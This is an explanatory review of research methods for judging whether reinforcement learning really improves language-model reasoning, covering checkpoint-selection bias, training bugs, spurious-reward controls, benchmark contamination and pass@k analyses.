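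Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the score by chance. Suppose RL has no effect at all, and a developer tests 20 checkpoints on AIME, once each, with the sampling error of 4.8 points found above. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, or 9 points. If each score is averaged over eight answers per question, the excess is still about 3 points. The base model gets no such advantage if the developer tests it only once.

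Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest average score on six mathematics benchmarks, then measured the gain on those same benchmarks. In an appendix, they also reported the best score any checkpoint reached on each benchmark. For the 1.5B model trained on one problem, choosing the checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the MATH-500 score from 72.8% to 74.0% and the score on the 40-question AMC from 51.6% to 54.4%. These differences are small compared with the total gains, but as large as the gaps between many competing methods.

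To avoid the bias, a developer can choose the checkpoint on separate validation problems, or fix the number of training steps in advance.

### When a bug weakens the rival method

The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare two ways of training a model. If they apply the rival method badly, their own will appear to add an ability that the rival can't provide.

Reasoning models are usually trained first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate worked solutions, and then with RL. In 2025, several teams proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two in a single stage, and reported better results than with SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two software bugs that weakened SFT.

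The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, such software splits each batch of examples into smaller parts, computes a change to the model from each part, and adds the changes together. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed dropped every change except the first. The mixed-policy methods ran on different software, so the bug affected only the method they were compared against.

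The other bug was in how some programs averaged the training error. They averaged it within each part and then averaged the results, without weighting by length. If one part has 1,000 answer tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the shorter part counts four times as much as one in the longer part, when all should count equally.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and a general benchmark.

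| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |

The model averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with correct SFT followed by RL, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. SRFT's own comparison was flawed in a different way, because its SFT learning rate was a tenth of what the other teams used. Better-tuned SFT cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT still led on three benchmarks outside mathematics, 62.5% to 59.9%.

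On Llama-3.1-8B the gap in mathematics was much larger, 43.7% against 21.5% for the best competing method. The 21.5% comes from a paper that used a different prompt template, so the comparison isn't entirely even. But Limozin and colleagues re-ran two mixed-policy methods with their own template, and both scored below 21.5%.

Limozin and colleagues trained their own models with three seeds, and the average for Qwen varied by only about 0.3 points. They re-ran competing methods only once each, but the gaps of about 8 and 11 points on Qwen are unlikely to be luck. For two of the five methods, they could not confirm that the original SFT runs contained the bugs, because the developers had not published the full settings. Mixed-policy training might help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, but none of the teams had tried this.

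A bug like DeepSpeed's is hard to notice because training still runs and the score still rises. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their diagnosis by running the same SFT recipe in a separate program, verl. The resulting model scored 53.8%, almost exactly the same as with the repaired software.

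## Would a meaningless reward have produced the same gain?

To test whether a gain from RL depends on rewarding correct answers, researchers can repeat the training run with the same model, problems and settings, but replace the score for correctness with a spurious reward, such as a coin toss. The spurious reward serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. If patients on the placebo recover as well as patients on the drug, the recoveries are no evidence that the drug works. Likewise, if accuracy rises as much with the spurious reward, the original gain is no evidence that the model learned from rewards for correct answers.

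Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
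| Incorrect | The most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. The gains shrink to about 6.5 points for random rewards and 14 for true ones when measured from the standardised starting score that Chandak and colleagues used. Random rewards then still produce almost half the gain from true ones.

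Other model families reacted very differently. Two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with true rewards and changed little with spurious ones. Llama models often got worse. Shao and colleagues also re-ran two published methods that use very little supervision, including Wang and colleagues' training on a single problem. Both methods worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. These re-runs may exaggerate the contrast a little, because Shao and colleagues used the same training problem for every model and did not tune the settings for the new ones.

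### How coin tosses can change a model

A random reward should teach a model nothing, even if most of the answers it rewards are right. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average and penalises answers that fall below it. When a coin toss sets the reward, a right answer is as likely to be penalised as rewarded, so over many tosses the two effects should cancel.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits each update, upsets this balance. They made several small updates to the model on each batch of rollouts. Clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when the rollout was generated. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but allows updates that would lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the opposite happens. Under random rewards, upward and downward updates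 cancel out on average within this range, so the only net effect is to pull probabilities outside the range back toward it.

For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach. Its probability can only leave the range at the bottom, where the remaining updates raise it. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, and beyond that point the remaining updates lower its probability. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

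Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although nothing ran the code and the model had to generate the output itself. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

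Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code explains the gain by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. They then trained with the reward withheld from any answer containing "python". The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code explains only part of the effect. Less repetition may explain another part, since rewarding the model for avoiding repetition also raised its score.

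With true rewards, the share of answers containing code also rose at first, but it fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. So the two kinds of training can reach similar scores in different ways. When a meaningless reward also raises scores, the size of a gain proves little, but the model may still have learned something from the true rewards.

### Is clipping strong enough?

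Oertell, Zhan and colleagues looked for the same bias in a much simpler problem, the two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Here, both machines paid equally well on average. A learner trained with plain policy gradient showed no preference, but one trained with GRPO drifted toward whichever machine it was already more likely to choose. The problem involves no mathematics, code or memorised answers, so the bias must come from the algorithm.

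Their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are harder to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' account. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely, did not change accuracy under random rewards but raised it under true rewards, as theory predicts. Under random rewards, GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another. If clipping reliably strengthened a useful habit, GRPO should have raised accuracy both times.

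In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. They trained the same model on the same problems with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues' account predicts.

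The factor of 17 is less decisive than it sounds, because it compares the sizes of the two effects and ignores their direction. Random pushes largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The sum of small pushes in the same direction would grow in proportion to the number of updates, and would catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence.

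Shao and colleagues had found no meaningful gain on average without clipping. But when they switched it off, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs ended with high scores. They also avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes. This gave steadier results, but the model received only an eighth as many updates, so it may just have had less opportunity to change. Because results varied so much, neither team did enough runs to show how much clipping contributes. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. Their revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation, although Chen and colleagues had published their objection two months earlier.

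### Had the model seen the test?

Contamination is another possible explanation. If a model saw the test problems during pre-training, RL might raise its score by making it better at recalling them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

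| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

In one case, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is too little to infer the rest of the question. It still correctly completed the question, which was about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

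Some endings are easy to guess, so this test needs a comparison model and a newer set of problems. When shown 80% of each problem, both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench. Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500 is far more than guessing could explain, and its drop to zero on the newest tests is strong evidence of contamination.

It's less clear that the model recalls the answers, and not just the questions. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% of the MATH-500 answers right, but it could have filled in the rest of the question from memory and then solved it. Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it couldn't do by repeating memorised answers.

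Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the training on problems that the model could not have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers were often long decimals that the model would rarely get exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for closeness:

reward = 1 − ½ × min(error, 1) − ½ × min(error / size of the true answer, 1)

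The experiment used 700 problems for training and 300 others for testing, separately for expressions with five and ten steps. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which gave the most credit to wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

This is good evidence that the large placebo effect on MATH-500 doesn't carry over to every kind of mathematics. But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in much more than their age, so Wu and colleagues go too far when they say the result rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the explanation and points to contamination. They also note that the model's token probabilities on the ten-step problems were typically around 50%, where clipping would have little effect, so we would expect the same failure under the clipping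 explanation.

Wu and colleagues combine the two explanations, clipping and memorisation. In their account, clipping favours likely tokens, and the tokens of memorised answers are very likely. Random rewards therefore help the model retrieve those answers once it has learned the format.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a math contest, by 10.2 points. But gains from spurious rewards, including random ones, largely vanished on the 2025 contest, which came out after the model, and true rewards did clearly better there. This fits well with the model having seen the 2024 problems in training, though both tests are small.

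### Memorisation shortcuts inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They began with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret Qwen's pattern as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, and they think forming it somewhat weakened the model's general grasp of language.

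Yan and colleagues then tried to locate the shortcut. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and several methods suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20. When they restored part of these layers to their state before RL, accuracy on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same kind of change made no difference on LiveMathBench.

The weak point is how Yan and colleagues decided which questions had leaked. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, but better formatting, better reasoning or luck could also cause that change. The model scored 78% before RL on the MATH-500 set used in this experiment, so it could evidently solve most of these questions under some conditions. Yan and colleagues also treat another test, MinervaMath, as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found that the model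 could complete fewer than 1% of its problems when given 60% of the text.

In their most useful experiment, the researchers intervened only when they detected the suspected shortcut. A detector read the activity in layer 19, and if the reading was unusually high, they damped 50 of the neurons most associated with it. Among 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, the detector fired on 79, and the damping made 19 of those answers wrong again. It never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 questions or on 100 from LiveMathBench.

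About 15% of the newly correct answers depended on activity that the detector found mainly on the older test. This suggests that memorisation contributed to the gain, but the other 85% stayed correct when that activity was damped. Stronger damping might have made more of them wrong, or they might have had other causes.

Contamination is also not confined to older models. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of completing partial problems in the later Qwen3-8B.

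### Models that are already good at the task

Spurious rewards might also work on any model that is already strong at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined several surprising claims about RL, including that a model can learn from a single training problem, that rewards needn't be very accurate, and that a model can learn from its wrong answers alone. Many of these results appeared only where the base model already had a high pass@k on the task. On harder tasks, the unusual methods produced little learning, while ordinary RL with correct rewards still worked.

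That gives developers a warning sign they can check before training, but it doesn't distinguish skill from memory, because either can give a model a high pass@k.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of contamination and strength on the task by training models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family with random rewards. One was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then training became unstable and the score dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that strength on the task matters and that contamination can't account for the effect.

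The Llama result is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and the teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The starting score is also suspiciously low. The much smaller R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised tests, well above what the 8-billion-parameter version reached even after training. Chen and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which may be too few for a model that reasons at length, and random-reward training may have improved the score by making answers shorter or easier to grade. Rescoring the saved answers with a longer limit and a lenient checker would test this.

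Their theory also explains less than they suggest. It measures how much useful signal a group of answers loses when random rewards replace true ones. If c of G answers are correct, the expected loss is

c × (G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. This helps explain why random rewards disturb strong models less. But both are still losses, so the formula doesn't explain why a model would improve.

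The effect of random rewards also depends on how difficult the problems are. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems instead of the easier collection, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. On the same AIME problems, the stronger QwQ-32B improved early in training. These results fit the finding in *Mirage or Method?* that the match between model and task matters more than which model is used.

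The explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account combines several. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had good habits and some memorised material that the test prompt didn't bring out reliably, and almost any training that made its answers more consistent could raise its score. How much each part contributed remains unknown. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists the question among four unresolved disagreements in the field. Its authors, Gupta and Joshi, point out that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A direct experiment would test several models on clean and contaminated problems, with clipping on and off, and repeat each combination with many seeds.

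### Controls for a claimed gain

Developers can use these controls without knowing the mechanism. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much a reward reveals about correctness:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of right answers refused a reward

A perfect reward has J = 1, a reward decided by a coin toss has J = 0, and a fully inverted reward has J = −1. If a model improves because correct answers are rewarded, its accuracy should rise with the first reward, stay about level with the second and fall with the third.

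A noisy reward differs from a meaningless one because it still carries information about correctness. A checker that reverses 40% of its verdicts still rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones (J = 0.2). In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with that much noise, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The random errors mostly cancelled, leaving enough signal for the model to learn from. This shows that RL tolerates mistakes in the reward, but not that correctness is irrelevant.

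| Control | Expected result if correct rewards drive the gain | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Accuracy stays about level | Training strengthens existing habits |
| Inverted rewards | Accuracy falls | The gain comes from format or from finishing answers |
| A second model family | Accuracy also rises | The gain depends on the first family's pre-training |
| Problems newer than the training data | The gain remains | The model had seen the old test |

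The random-reward run needs several seeds because GRPO can raise or lower accuracy by chance. It takes as much compute as the real run. That was about a day on eight GPUs for Shao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, but it could be prohibitive for the largest models.

Shao and colleagues' incorrect reward was milder than an inverted reward, which would credit every wrong answer. Theirs credited only one particular wrong answer that the model had found plausible. They suggest that many of these answers were nearly correct, and that the model still had to work through the problem and finish to earn the reward. This makes the 24.1-point gain less paradoxical than the reward's name implies.

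Few studies can yet show that their result holds in a second model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families and including spurious rewards as a control. The second family should have different pre-training data. If that data is public, as OLMo's is, researchers can also search it for test problems.

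New problems should match the old ones in difficulty and style, or a smaller gain could just mean that the new test is harder. Newly written contest problems match better than generated arithmetic, although arithmetic problems can be generated in unlimited numbers, which makes the scores more precise.

If a gain passes all four controls, rewarding right answers probably caused it, though it could still be sharpening. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but 16 attempts are too few to find rare successes.

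## Could the base model already solve the problem if given enough attempts?

A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries can easily fail all sixteen attempts. Other researchers have therefore given base models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem even once, RL has at most made it more reliable on that problem.

### Pass@k and the crossover plot

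If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems in a test. Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from sampled answers. They could draw k answers to each problem and see whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one correct one:

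pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 256 answers are right, the estimate of pass@64 is about 44%. This estimator is unbiased, which means it is right on average over many repetitions. Substituting c/n for p in the first formula would give about 40%, and such estimates are too low on average. When k equals n, the unbiased formula can only give 1 (at least one right answer) or 0 (none), so estimates at the far end of a pass@k curve are the noisiest.

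A crossover plot shows pass@k for the base model and the RL-trained model as k grows. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves 70 of them 60% of the time and the other 30 never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. The base model overtakes it at 24 attempts, and by 256 attempts it solves nearly all of them, while the trained model stays at 70%.

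### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew such plots for many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained with RL. The six tests ranged from school problems to AIME. The models usually had up to 128 attempts at each problem, but up to 1,024 on the two small contests, AIME 2024 and AMC. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

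The trained models led with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of undergraduate science and mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with images, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned somewhat.

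Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked answers, did expand the range of problems the model could solve. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model with RL, did not. The test can therefore detect an expansion. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods make correct answers more frequent but don't extend the range of problems the base model can already solve.

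Part of the crossover occurs because RL makes a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k.

They also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's answers, because it gives them a low perplexity. This evidence comes from only two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely tokens that decide the answer. If five such tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 1%, they raise the perplexity by only about 2% but make the whole answer ten billion times less likely.

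The crossover is also less consistent than it looks in the plots. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| GRPO training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
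| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 and less than a point behind it on Omni-MATH. Three of the five other RL algorithms tested slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on both benchmarks. The trained model fell clearly behind only with longer training.

### Lucky guesses

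More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or 64%, so blind guessing would "solve" about 19 of the 30 AIME problems. Real models don't guess blindly, so their rate of success by luck could be higher or lower.

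To address this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K's school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

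These are small samples, and judging reasoning by eye is hard. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two mistakes. In a problem about what the residents of Aimeville own, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The mistakes cancel out, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

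Guessing can't explain the whole crossover, though, because the base models also caught up in programming, where it is almost impossible to write a program that passes all its unit tests by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", or written reasoning. They compared the 32-billion-parameter DAPO-trained model with its base model, using a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning. The trained model scored higher on this measure for every number of attempts, K, up to 1,024.

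Their theory explains how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, so 26% of answers are right. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, so RL reinforces sound reasoning. This works only if the model already produces some sound reasoning, so the theory fits the view that RL sharpens existing abilities at least as well as the view that it adds new ones.

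The experiment is better evidence of expansion, but it depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked the judge manually and found it reliable, but at large K even rare errors matter. If a model reached the right answer 40 times through flawed reasoning and the judge wrongly accepted 2% of such attempts, the model would get credit for the problem 55% of the time. A judge that rejected brief but valid reasoning might instead disadvantage the base model.

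Another remedy is to require a minimum success rate. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Cover@0.2, for instance, ignores every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with the weight

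k × (1 − τ)^(k − 1)

At k = 256, more than 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on computer-generated mathematics problems and tested it on problems outside the training distribution. Averaged over five tasks, GRPO training raised the share of problems the model solved in at least 20% of attempts (Cover@0.2) from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it solved in at least 80% of attempts (Cover@0.8) from 1.1% to 12.0%. On a probability task, the starting model beat the trained ones when it had very many attempts, but its score dropped sharply when at least 2.5% of attempts had to be correct. Problems of that type can have as few as 30 possible answers, in which case random guessing would succeed within 100 attempts about 97% of the time.

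Cover@τ filters out lucky guesses, but it can make sharpening look like a new ability. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 50%, the problem then counts as solved at τ = 0.2 when it didn't before, even though the base model could already solve it.

### Training on problems the model can already solve

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the way RLVR usually works makes such losses likely. In a typical run the model writes eight answers to each problem. If one of them is right, the simplest estimate of the success rate is 1/8, which gives

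pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256

When pass@256 on a problem is already within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, more training on that problem can't noticeably raise it, but can still concentrate probability on the answers the model already prefers. The model may then lose rare routes to other solutions. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining and estimate that most RLVR updates are of this kind.

The estimate of 1/8 assumes that one success in eight attempts reflects the model's true success rate. If the true rate is 0.2%, the model still has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 40%. Such cases should be a small minority unless the training set is very hard, so the argument holds for most updates.

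Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or complete passes, through about 7,500 problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

In another run, the model learned only from problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, so Chen and colleagues used an algorithm that scores each wrong answer −1 and makes it less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two benchmarks they examined. Training only on problems where more of the eight answers were correct tended to lower pass@256.

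That result is striking because the training never reinforced a correct answer. But the base model could probably already solve many of the problems if given enough attempts. Even if a problem has a pass@256 of 99%, all eight attempts fail 87% of the time. Making common wrong answers less likely also spreads probability over the alternatives, which could raise pass@256 just by making the attempts more varied.

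Chen and colleagues then built a training method that gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes. On the three larger tests, it raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points and kept pass@256 level with the base model's or slightly higher. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, but the results suggest that RL can make a model more reliable without narrowing what it can solve.

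### Problems that become solvable by chance

Chen and colleagues also tracked 976 individual problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench through ordinary RLVR. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. By epoch 2, the trained model had solved 70 of those 265. At epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

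Some of the 38 "newly solved" problems may not have needed any training. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 23% chance (1 − 0.999^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Given 100 such problems and 256 attempts at each, it would solve about 23 and miss about 77. If it tried again without further training, it would solve about 17 or 18 of the problems it had missed, and miss about as many of those it had solved.

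Chance alone would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average. The 152 losses far outnumber the 38 gains, so RL must have made some problems harder for the model to solve, but the gains could be mostly noise.

Chen and colleagues use an exact statistical test to deal with this. If training had no effect on a problem, each success would be equally likely to fall among the 256 attempts before training or the 256 after it. The probability that all c successes fall in the later set is then

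C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3% for five and less than 1% for seven. Of the 38 problems, 21 had one success and three had five or more. By contrast, 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

Three of 265 is not many, and researchers who examine hundreds of problems should expect a few unlikely results. Chen and colleagues also point to 68 problems that the model solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints. But if the base model's success rate on a problem were 0.3%, it would fail to solve it in 46% of sets of 256 attempts and solve it in the rest, so repeated success after an initial failure would be common even without training.

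A simpler control would be to sample the untrained model another 256 times and count how many of the 265 problems it solves. Chen and colleagues did not report this. Without that count, their tracking is weak evidence that RLVR adds new solutions, though it is strong evidence that RLVR loses some.

### Reports of expansion

Yue and colleagues' experiments left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged training, is often cited as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can do so. More recent studies have tried changing what the model trains on, or giving it tools.

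In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each round of training by giving the model 256 attempts at every training problem. They picked 20 to 43 problems that it solved rarely or never and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to them. Then they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Three rounds raised average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

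Across the five models, Cai and colleagues counted 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the base models had solved. The 538 may be too high, because it includes 86 failures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while that model's benchmark scores imply only 53.

The gain is too large and too lopsided to be resampling noise alone, but it can't be attributed to RL alone. The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found can expand the range of problems a model solves. Separating the two effects would require training a model on the same solutions without RL, and Cai and colleagues report no such comparison.

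Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. The much smaller R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% with one attempt in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. A short length limit or an unsuitable prompt may have lowered the larger model's starting scores, which would make its improvement look bigger than it was.

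For models that use tools, more attempts can't always make up for too few rounds of tool use in each attempt. A question about the nationality of a film's director may take one search to find the director and another to find the nationality. A model allowed only one search per attempt will usually fail, however many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of tool use.

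Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. They then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. As a control, they included mathematics problems without tools.

| 100 test problems of each kind | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
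| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but it moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead tended to grow with more attempts. This is the reverse of the usual crossover. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not.

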